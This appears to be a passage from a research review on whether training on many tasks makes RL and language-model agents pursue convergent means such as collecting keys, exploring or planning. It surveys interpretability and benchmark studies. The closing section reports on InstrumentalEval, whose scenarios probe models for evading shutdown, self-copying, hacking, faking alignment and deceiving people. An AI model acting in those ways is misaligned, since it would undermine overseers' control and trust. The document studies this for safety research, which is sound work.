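Two further experiments with Cheese on a Dish help explain why habits survive. When levels were sampled at random and 0.1% of them were distinguishing levels, the agents gradually stopped making the mistake if they trained beyond the usual 200 million steps. With lower shares of distinguishing levels, even 1.5 billion steps weren't enough. This fits the first theorem if longer training lowers the tolerance.

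The other experiment changed how prominent the dish was in the agent's input. The main version encoded the dish's position six times and the cheese's only once. When the dish's position was also encoded only once, even random sampling worked fairly well with few distinguishing levels. Agents seem more likely to learn a proxy that is easy to pick out. This supports the rival explanation of the key habit, that keys became a target because they were easier to learn about than chests.

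### Does later training remove a habit?

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied what happens to an old goal when an agent learns a new one. This matters to developers who hope to train away a bad habit. They trained 12 agents to reach one object in a maze, such as a red cross, then trained copies of these agents on a second object, which gave 96 more agents. To measure each agent's preferences, they put it in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

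The preferences were consistent enough that a single score for each object correctly predicted, in about 90% of held-out pairs, which of the two objects an agent would reach more often. Agents still favoured the colours and shapes of their first goal after training on the second. If both goals shared a feature, such as being red, the preference for that feature grew stronger, and the agents learned less about the second goal's new features.

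In these runs, the second stage of training contained only the new object, so a preference for the old one never reduced the agent's reward. The preference survived for the same reason as the habit of collecting every key. If the second effect also holds for means, a key that is useful at every stage of training would become increasingly attractive, and the agent would learn less about the features that show whether the key is needed.

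That is speculative, because the objects in these mazes were goals, not means. Brown and Young also trained each agent only once, and a model that ignored the order of the two stages predicted the preferences almost as well as their main model. Early training has some lasting effect, but the order of training seems to explain only a small part of the result.

### One goal, many layouts

The mazes in Keys and Chests differed in layout, but the agents always earned reward by opening chests. The experiments therefore show that an agent trained on a single goal can learn to pursue a means out of habit, or even as a goal in itself. They don't show that keys were a convergent means for the agent, because it never had a second goal that keys could help it reach.

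Adding goals could strengthen or weaken the habit. A goal for which keys are useless works like a distinguishing level, because fetching a key then takes time and earns nothing. If keys are useless for one goal in ten, corrective tasks are about as common as they were when random sampling removed the habit in Keys and Chests. If keys are useless for only one goal in a hundred, the habit might survive. Broad training would then remove habits that serve only some goals and keep those that serve nearly all of them, as Ngo and colleagues conjecture.

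These thresholds come from one small game and may exaggerate the danger for goal-conditioned agents. The mouse had to compare the number of keys with the number of chests, while a goal-conditioned agent can read that its goal doesn't involve keys. But language-model agents have also been drawn to useless keys, so reading the goal doesn't guarantee that an agent will ignore them.

The choice of training tasks also matters. XLand's dynamic task generation discarded tasks that were too easy. An agent that wasted 50 steps on a useless habit but earned reward on the other 850 would score far above the limit, so the screening would discard the task. Habits that waste little time may therefore have survived in XLand partly because training kept removing the tasks that could have corrected them.

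## Evidence from inside the networks: cached habit, planning or task inference

An agent that collects useless keys could be acting on reflex, planning with a wrong idea of what keys do, or testing whether they work. Behaviour often isn't enough to tell which, but each explanation also predicts something about the network's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. If the agent is planning, its activations should contain information about moves it hasn't made yet, and altering that information should change its route. If it is inferring its task, they should contain some record of the evidence so far, while a reflex needs neither kind of information.

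### Does variety favour search?

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) argue in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that broad training should lead to less caching. Training can produce good behaviour by tuning the network's stored responses or by producing a network that searches for a good action in each new situation. Stored responses have to cover every kind of situation in advance, while a search only has to find an action for the current one.

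Their model has N task instances, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training has a budget of P bits of optimisation, where one bit halves the set of candidate policies. A network that can do x bits of search on the spot uses up f(x) of the budget, and the N instances share the rest. Each instance therefore gets

(P − f(x))/N + x

and the model assumes that training ends up with the x that makes this total largest. Suppose, purely for illustration, that P is 10,000 and f(x) = x², so that stronger search becomes steadily more expensive to build. The best x is then N/2, up to a limit of 100, where search takes the whole budget.

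| Task instances (N) | Bits from search, per instance | Bits from stored responses, per instance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 997.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 75 |
| 200 or more | 100 | 0 |

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions. The most important one here is that no two instances share any part of their solution. Convergent means violate this assumption because they help in nearly every instance. If taking the key is right in 90% of levels, training has to instil that habit only once for it to help in 90% of levels, however many there are. A more realistic version of the model would therefore predict that agents search for whatever differs between tasks and store whatever the tasks have in common. The best chess and Go programs work this way, with a tree search that relies on learned rules of thumb. The stored part might contain skills like the walking and box-pushing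 that other researchers extracted into shared policies.

An agent that searches can still pursue the wrong goal. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that trains in mazes where every door is red. It may learn to search for red things, and would then efficiently find the wrong objects in a maze with blue doors. An agent could similarly search for keys as a goal in themselves, so the argument counts against a reflex to grab keys but not against this possibility.

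### Planning without a built-in planner

In 2019 this was theory, and Hubinger and colleagues expected learned search mainly in more advanced systems. The best evidence since then comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that had learned Sokoban from 250 million steps of model-free training. Its memory has the same grid layout as the board, and the network updates this memory three times before each move. The researchers trained linear probes, which classify using weighted sums of activations, to predict for each square the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, if it ever did, and the direction from which the agent would next step onto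 it. Probes given the agent's memory did far better than probes given only the board, so the network had computed most of this information itself.

The plans decoded by the probes also became more accurate when the agent had to stand still for its first five moves, which gave it 15 extra memory updates while the board stayed the same. During training, this extra time began to help the agent solve more levels at about the point when the probes could first decode its plans.

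Information in a network need not affect what the network does, so Bush and colleagues also changed the agent's plans. They built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and 200 with a short and a long route for a box. The agent normally uses the short route. They added to its memory the pattern that the probes associated with "never" along the short route, and the pattern for the first move of the long one. As a control, they added random patterns of similar size. The table shows the share of levels that the agent then solved by the long route.

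| Layer of the network | Agent's route: probe patterns | Agent's route: random patterns | Box's route: probe patterns | Box's route: random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Results with the random patterns varied widely from one set to the next, but the probe patterns worked much better on average in every column. This is good evidence that the agent follows its internal plan. The evidence that it also evaluates plans is weaker, because it consists mostly of individual examples in which the agent plans an obvious route, then drops it for a longer one that works.

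Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how a network of the same design builds its plans. Its memory has 96 channels, each of which holds one number for every square. In 59 of them, a high number at a square means that a box or the agent will later move from there in a particular direction, or in one of several. When the researchers erased what these 59 channels had carried over from the previous step, the share of levels solved dropped by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, and doing it to a random 37 of the 59 lowered it by 41.3%.

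The network's weights extend a route one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Where a route runs into an obstacle, a negative value spreads back along it and erases the last few steps, which lets an alternative take over. The researchers found similar weights in four more networks they trained separately. They also understood the mechanism well enough to adjust it. The agent had trained only on boards of 10 by 10 squares, but it solved a 40 by 40 level after they made the route-extending weights 1.4 times larger.

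The agent therefore stores the rules for extending a route and works out the route anew in each level. Its planning still includes a habit of extending routes in a straight line until something stops them, because the weights that continue a route straight are larger than those that turn it.

Sokoban agents always have the same goal, so an agent can learn to plan without training on many goals. Varied layouts and irreversible mistakes may be enough, which fits Hubinger and colleagues' argument if each layout counts as an instance. But the network's design suits the puzzle unusually well, because its memory is laid out like the board and is updated several times per move. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a different kind of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment. XLand's agents saw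 only what was in front of them and could undo most of their mistakes, so they had less opportunity and less need to plan.

### Can variety replace a planner?

If variety favours search, agents without a built-in planner should catch up with planning agents as their training becomes more varied. *Consciousness-Inspired Spatio-Temporal Abstractions for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Alver and colleagues, 2023) compares a planning agent, Skipper, with a model-free agent that has the same basic network. Skipper generates a set of intermediate situations, estimates the distances and rewards between them, plans a route through them and heads for the next one.

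Both agents had to cross a 12-by-12 grid to reach a goal. Each cell had a 40% chance of being lava, but there was always a safe path. Stepping into lava ended the episode. The agents trained for 1.5 million steps on 1, 5, 25, 50 or 100 levels, or on a new level in every episode. The researchers then tested them on new levels with 25% to 55% lava and repeated each run 20 times.

With 50 training levels, the model-free agent did well on those levels and badly on new ones. Zhao's (2025) thesis, *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, returns to these experiments and suggests that the agent had probably memorised its levels. The thesis also reports that when random actions replaced one in ten of the agents' choices, the model-free agent fell behind even a planning agent that had generally done badly on these tasks. This supports the memorisation explanation,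 because an agent that has memorised a route has no other strategy to use once a random action takes it off that route.

The model-free agent improved when trained on more levels, but it matched Skipper only when every episode used a new level. The number of training steps was the same throughout, so the improvement came from the variety of levels, and the agent learned from it something that Skipper's designers had to build in.

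The result also bears on convergent means, because an agent that reaches the goal in a new level must have avoided every lava trap on the way. Training on endless layouts made this skill general, whereas XLand's agents, which had never encountered a trap, fell into the chasms. However, lava was always harmful in these levels, so the experiment can't show whether the agent would avoid it out of habit where it was harmless.

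We also can't tell from success rates what replaced the planner. The model-free agent may have learned some form of search, or a good set of reflexes, such as heading for the goal and stepping around lava. Skipper also differs from this agent in attending only to the parts of the grid that matter for its next target, and it did worse on new levels when the researchers removed this feature. Varied training may therefore have helped the model-free agent partly by improving its attention.

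Researchers could settle this by training the Sokoban probes on model-free agents that had practised on 50, 100 or unlimited levels. If the probes decoded an agent's future route more accurately as the number of levels grew, and changing the route in its memory redirected the agent, training on more levels would have produced planning. If success rose but the probes still could not decode the routes, reflexes would be the better explanation.

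### Why experimenting can be the best policy

An agent that doesn't know its task has a good reason to try things out, even if it has no habit of doing so. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) explains why training on many tasks can teach an agent with memory to do this almost as well as possible.

In each training episode, a program draws a task at random and hides it from the agent, which sees only what has happened so far. Several tasks could have produced the same history, and those that make it more likely will have produced it more often. Averaging an action's results over all the times this history came up in training therefore gives each task the same weight as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence. A network that learns these averages acts as if it had calculated those weights.

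Suppose an agent can choose between two slot machines. Long experience shows that the old one pays 1 on 55% of pulls. The new one has a fixed payout rate that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. After w wins in n pulls, the chance that the new machine pays next time is (w + 1)/(n + 2), so it starts at 1/2 and moves to 2/3 if the first pull wins or 1/3 if it loses.

- **One pull left:** the old machine is better, with 0.55 against 0.5.
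- **Two pulls left:** the old machine earns 1.10 on average. Trying the new one first, and returning to the old one after a loss, earns 0.5 + 1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 0.55 = 1.108.
- **Twenty pulls left:** the old machine earns 11. Trying the new one once, and staying with it only if it pays, earns about 12.06, and a more patient strategy can do better still.

The best policy gives up 0.05 of expected reward on the first pull to learn something it can use later, but it doesn't do so on the last pull. A cruder strategy, Thompson sampling, chooses each machine with the probability that it is the better one, so it would try the new machine 45% of the time even on the last pull, when the information is no longer useful. Ortega and colleagues describe ways to train either kind of agent, so an agent may experiment without weighing up what it will learn. AdA's first trials were nearly identical whether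 one trial or eight lay ahead, which doesn't show which kind of agent it is.

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested the theory on 14 small tasks for which they could calculate the best possible strategy. Ten were prediction tasks. In the other four, the agent chose between two machines with unknown payouts on each of 20 pulls. Fully trained networks were virtually indistinguishable from the best strategy on all 14 tasks.

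The researchers then compared the agent's inner workings with those of the best strategy. For machines that either pay or don't, the best strategy depends only on the number of wins and losses on each machine. The researchers trained a separate network to translate the agent's memory into this summary, and the translated state led to almost exactly the same choices. Translation in the other direction worked less well, probably because the agents' memory also keeps irrelevant details, such as the order of wins and losses. The match in choices is more informative than the match in memory, because on the slot machines even untrained networks retained enough information about their inputs to match the summary fairly well.

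This is the clearest case of task inference inside a network, although the tasks were tiny and the agents' training had run its full course. The agents' experimenting depends on a running record of evidence, so it stops once they have enough. The network doesn't reason about probabilities each time, because its weights already store a learned rule for how each new observation should change the memory. Ortega and colleagues call this amortised inference. Stored rules can fail outside the conditions in which they were learned. In *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023), every network's predictions got worse on sequences longer than those in training, which the paper describes as a signature of this kind of inference. The *XLand* agent AdA also eventually stopped improving when it had more trials than it was used to.

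An agent that experiments optimally can also appear to act out of habit. Suppose the agent from the example, whose weights are now fixed, moves to a place where new machines never pay. Its memory starts empty in each episode, so it tries the new machine at the start of every 20-pull episode and loses at least 0.55 each time. An observer who counted useless pulls over many episodes might conclude that it had a cached habit. The difference would show only within an episode, where the agent soon stops trying the new machine and an agent with a fixed habit continues. A test for useless keys should therefore count the first pickup in each episode separately from later ones.

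### What XLand's agents represent

Stooke and colleagues also recorded the XLand agent's activations during 30,000 episodes on test tasks, from its memory, the part that processes the goal, and the goal-attention module. For each part, they fitted a Kohonen network, a two-dimensional map that places similar activations close together. They then checked whether a moment's position on the map revealed particular facts, such as whether the agent was holding an object. They counted a fact as represented if guesses based on the map would be right at least 80% of the time, giving equal total weight to moments when the fact was true and moments when it was false.

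By this standard, the agent represents whether its goal is satisfied. Since it doesn't see its reward, it must infer this by comparing what it sees with the goal. This strengthens the case that the agent with the three cubes stopped because it recognised a solution, although its estimate of future reward was still low. An agent that can tell when it has succeeded can use trial and error selectively, and doesn't need a fixed routine for moving objects.

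When the agent was earning reward through one goal option, the maps showed that it represented that option's conditions correctly. But the researchers found no sign, in any of the three parts, that it tracked the conditions in the options it wasn't pursuing. They conclude that its understanding of the world is good but focused on the option it is currently following.

That makes it unlikely that the agent deliberately keeps its options open, which would require it to track the alternatives and detect when an action was about to make one harder to reach. Switching between goal options requires less, because the agent can change course when its estimate for one option jumps, even if it did nothing earlier to protect that option.

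The negative result is weaker evidence than the positive one. A Kohonen map picks up the main differences between activations, so it can miss information that a probe trained to look for it would find. Looking for every condition in the goal at once is also a demanding test. And unlike the Sokoban researchers, Stooke and colleagues didn't alter the representations, so their analysis shows what information the agent's activations contain but not whether the agent acts on it.

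A cached habit of keeping options open wouldn't need any of this information. An agent could stay away from edges, or close to useful objects, without representing what it would lose by doing otherwise. The maps can't rule out such a habit, though the agents' falls into the chasms are evidence against it.

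## Language-model agents trained on many tasks

Unlike XLand's agents, a language model first learns to predict text, mostly written by people, in a stage called pretraining. Developers may then use reinforcement learning to train it as an agent, which reads a description of its situation, writes an action, reads the result and writes another. Human text includes many examples of people looking around a new room, asking questions before deciding, and picking up every key in a game, so a model can copy these habits before it receives any reward.

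This makes it harder to find the cause of a behaviour. Comparing one model before and after reinforcement learning shows what that training added to pretraining, but few studies also vary the range of training tasks.

### Asking useful questions in new games

Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Generally Curious Agent*, trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on ten groups of text games in which the agent has only a few turns to find something hidden. The games include twenty questions, Wordle, Mastermind, Battleship, Minesweeper, a murder mystery and customer-service calls. In another group, the agent gets 20 pulls on several slot machines and must then name the one that pays best.

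The model played most training tasks 20 times, with settings that made its play more varied. The researchers paired the quickest success at each task with a randomly chosen worse attempt. They trained the model to imitate the successes, then to make the better attempt in each pair more likely than the worse one. This substitute for full reinforcement learning takes less computation because the model learns from stored games instead of playing new ones as it improves.

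Training on about 22,500 recorded attempts from all ten groups raised the model's average success rate by 47%. To test transfer, the researchers trained it on nine groups and tested it on the tenth. When the slot machines were left out, success on them rose from 42.25% to 62.25%, although the test set for that group contained only one problem. The model also improved on the other left-out groups they highlight, but only minimally on Mastermind.

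These results support the claim that general behaviours appear, in this case task inference. The trained model also needed fewer turns, so it hadn't simply learned to ask as many questions as possible. But gathering information was useful in every group, so the experiment can't show whether the model would stop gathering it where it was useless.

The method also relies heavily on pretraining, because it can only reinforce good play that the model already produces some of the time. Tajwar and colleagues expect it to work worse with a weaker starting model. They predict that more task groups would improve transfer further, but the transfer tests always used nine.

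### When rewarding results reduces exploration

In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) found that rewarding agents for completing tasks made them explore less. If reinforcement learning turned convergent means into habits, these agents should have explored more, since information helps with most tasks. The researchers put agents in three text worlds (a household, a world of science experiments and a crafting game) and gave them no task except to explore for up to 100 steps. They then measured how much of a checklist of places, objects and possible actions each agent had discovered.

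Reinforcement learning that rewarded only completed tasks lowered the average share from 28.5% to 18.8% for one model and from 22.2% to 12.6% for another. In the science world, the second model explored for an average of 63 steps before training and seven after. The trained agents stopped early despite an explicit instruction to explore, though they may have had less need to look around because they had learned how such worlds work.

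Mixing in some training that rewarded exploration itself raised one model's success rate on ordinary tasks from 73.9% to 77.2%, and to 79.5% if it could explore first. The agent trained only on tasks gained nothing from exploring first. Ordinary training only weakly reinforces exploration when the gain is a few percentage points, just as it only weakly discourages a useless habit when the loss is small.

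*Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (2025) describes a similar narrowing in Sokoban, Sudoku and a game about crossing a frozen lake. Standard reinforcement learning slightly improved the agent's most likely attempt but lowered the chance that at least one of eight attempts would succeed.

*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gave an agent up to three attempts at each task and let it write notes to itself between them. A success on the second attempt counted for 0.6 of a success on the first, and one on the third for 0.36. The control agent trained on the same tasks with the same number of attempts, but its attempts were independent of one another.

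| Minesweeper: success within | 1 attempt | 2 attempts | 3 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate attempts in training | 52.0% | 54.9% | 55.1% |
| Linked attempts in training | 44.1% | 66.4% | 74.4% |

The agent with linked attempts did worse at first and much better later, as one would expect if it used its first attempt partly to learn. Whether this gives a higher score overall depends on the discount factor. Suppose one agent succeeds in half of its attempts regardless of what it has seen, while another succeeds in 40% of first attempts and 70% of later ones. With the discount factor of 0.6, they score almost the same, 0.695 and 0.697. With 0.9, the second agent scores higher, at 0.88 against 0.83. Jiang and colleagues found that Minesweeper benefited from a higher discount factor.

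Linking attempts also helped with two kinds of household task that were not in training. The agent with linked attempts succeeded on 81.0% of one kind and 50.2% of the other, compared with 58.1% and 36.0% for the agent without them. Both agents had equally broad training, so the difference came from linking the attempts. AdA's improvement likewise depended on how many attempts it usually had in training.

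### Finding information and using it

Some language-model agents explore without special training. In *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026), leading models did most of their scanning and measuring in the first few steps of a navigation task, then mostly moved. The amount of exploration varied widely between models, but they explored less once they had information, which suggests this wasn't a fixed habit. The paper compares finished models, so it can't show whether pretraining or reinforcement learning taught them to explore this way.

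Agents also do not always use the information they find. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, planted complete solutions in the environments of three standard tests. In a test of command-line work, agents came across the solution in 79–81% of runs but used it in only 37–50%. In a test of app use, agents found documentation of a command that "returns the complete solution to this task" in over 90% of attempts but used the command in under 7%.

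An agent with a general habit of using anything helpful it finds should have done better. Engländer and colleagues conclude that agents fetch the information they expect but rarely change their plans when they find something unexpected. Some agents may also have treated the planted solution as cheating, in which case ignoring it would be a sign of good training. A cleaner test would plant something useful that doesn't look like cheating, such as a faster tool.

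### Adding more kinds of task

The closest equivalent of the Banyan experiments varied the number of puzzle types used to train language models. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) introduced 400 programs that each generate one type of problem, such as sorting a list or solving a Sudoku, and check the answers. It set aside 50 types for testing and trained models on sets of up to 256 of the others. Models trained on more types did better on the unseen ones. *Forge* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which trained on ten kinds of optimisation problem, also found that variety improved transfer more than the amount of data did.

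Both studies used problems with a single written answer, so the models had nothing to explore or collect. Results from interactive tasks are less consistent:

- **Tool use.** In *EnvFactory* (2026), a model trained on 50, 75 or 85 simulated sets of software tools. More environments improved its score on new tasks, but the step from 75 to 85 added less than the step from 50 to 75.
- **Single worlds.** Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained agents in one of five text worlds and tested them in all five. Training on household tasks raised one model's score there from 26.6 to 92.0, but its scores elsewhere rose by only 3.1 points on average. After training in a simple grid world, the same model's score at online shopping fell from 28.6 to 10.3. Training on a mixture of worlds gave better-balanced results.
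- **Visual worlds.** Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, drew on a pool of 200 environments that agents see as images. With a fixed amount of computing power, adding types didn't steadily improve performance and sometimes reduced it.

The visual results have at least two possible causes. More types meant less practice on each, as in the Banyan runs, and the types also interfered with each other. One model trained on a mixture of environments scored 10.7% lower on average than separate models trained on one environment each. With text in place of images and the same rules, the loss was only 1.3%. So the same range of tasks can help or hurt depending on how the agent perceives them.

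Zhu and colleagues also measure breadth by the abilities that environments require, which is a better measure than the number of environments. They used a language model to identify the abilities used in recorded play, such as locating a target, and listed 72 core abilities across the pool. They then selected 30 environments that together covered all 72 with little overlap or interference. Training on these 30 could beat training on all 200. This fits Shah's rule of thumb, because extra environments that require the same abilities add little. The abilities that most environments require would be candidates for convergent means.

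Training can also improve skills far from the training tasks. In *AgentMercury*, Jeong and Yoon (2026) trained a small model in simulated businesses from a collection of 4,783, each with its own software and records. The model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 45.9 to 56.0. Better step-by-step reasoning is a more likely explanation than habits specific to business software, which can't account for a gain in mathematics. But the study compared the model with itself before training, so we can't tell whether the gain came from the variety of businesses or from the extra practice.

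### A key without a door

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* directly tests whether an agent has a habit of collecting keys it doesn't need. The agent, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B, saw each small maze as text and chose one move at a time. In one set of mazes, a locked door blocked the way to the goal square, and the agent needed a key, which it could pick up by stepping on it. In another set, the researchers removed the door but left the key. In a third, two equally short paths led to the goal, and a useless key lay on one of them.

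| Maze | Reached the goal | Picked up the key |
|---|---|---|
| Locked door, key needed | 100% | 100% |
| No door, useless key | 98.9% | 17.0% |
| Two equal paths, useless key on one | 71.4% | 67.3% |
| The same two paths, no key | 75.5% | – |

The agent could carry out the intermediate step when its goal required it. Without the door, it left the key alone in 83% of runs, so it wasn't just grabbing keys by reflex. But when both paths were equally good, it still preferred the one with the key, taking it about two times in three.

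The researchers suggest that the model's training associated keys with progress in games, and that the goal in the prompt didn't always override this association. If so, the habit would come from human text and wouldn't require reinforcement learning on many tasks. In Keys and Chests, by contrast, the agent learned to collect keys by earning reward in the game.

The evidence for this explanation is thin. The prompt explained what keys and doors are, which may have suggested to the agent that the key mattered. The researchers report that 75% of the agent's mistaken moves in the mazes without a door were towards the key. However, fewer than 3% of its moves were mistakes, and even a random wrong move would often lead towards the key. Replacing the key with a meaningless object would show whether the effect is specific to keys. With the key on one path, the agent succeeded in about four fewer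 runs in a hundred, which could be chance.

When the path with the key is just as short as the other, this test can show that the agent prefers it, but not that the agent would take a longer path to get the key. The mazes without a door are a closer test of caching. The agent collected the key in a minority of those runs, though some of the pickups may also have been harmless.

### Shutdown, copies and deception

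The studies so far concern modest means such as information and keys. In *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) looked at the more worrying ones in the theory of instrumental convergence. They created a test called InstrumentalEval to measure whether language models trained by reinforcement learning are more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Its 76 scenarios fall into six categories: evading shutdown, hacking computers, making copies of itself, hiding unwanted behaviour, strategically appearing aligned, and deceiving people. Another language model judges whether each answer contains the behaviour.

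Models trained in different ways usually also differ in size, in the text they learned from and in the example answers they trained on, so a difference in their scores could come from any of these. Even a clear effect of reinforcement learning would not show whether the number of tasks mattered.

Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, removed much of this problem by running the test on 16 saved versions of the seven-billion-parameter OLMo-3, all with the same pretraining. The earliest version had learned from example answers. The next had also trained on pairs of better and worse answers, and the rest had increasing amounts of reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics and coding. A second judge read the same answers to check the scoring.

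| Version of the model | Scenarios with instrumental answers, out of 76 | Agreement between the two judges |
|---|---|---|
| After example answers | 19 (25%) | 75% |
| After answer pairs | 29 (38%) | 64% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 35 (46%) | 55% |
| End of reinforcement learning | 9 (12%) | 88% |

Most of the early rise came before reinforcement learning began. The further rise to 46% is uncertain, because it amounts to six scenarios and the judges disagreed most at that point. The later fall is better established, since a larger model from the same family also gave fewer instrumental answers at the end of reinforcement learning (22%) than after training on example answers (36%).

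Alparslan and colleagues suggest that a reward for correct mathematics or code gives a model little reason to acquire resources or preserve itself, and may just narrow the range of what it writes. That fits the narrower exploration in the text worlds. On this evidence, reinforcement learning doesn't automatically strengthen convergent means, even in a model that already produces some of them.

The test has little to do with caching, because it scores what a model writes about an imagined situation rather than what it does. Some prompts are also leading, such as a question about how an AI system would deal with climate sceptics at a conference, including any steps that people might not immediately notice. A lower score might mean that the model no longer reasons this way, or only that it no longer writes the reasoning down.

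The researchers also didn't vary how many kinds of task the model trained on. A better experiment would combine their saved versions with the approach of Zeng and colleagues, by giving copies of one model reinforcement learning on 4, 16, 64 or 256 kinds of interactive task. Each copy, and one with no reinforcement learning, would then face the same 76 scenarios and the mazes with useless keys. If the copy without reinforcement learning already tended to go for the keys, and this tendency didn't grow with the number of tasks, pretraining would be the likelier source.
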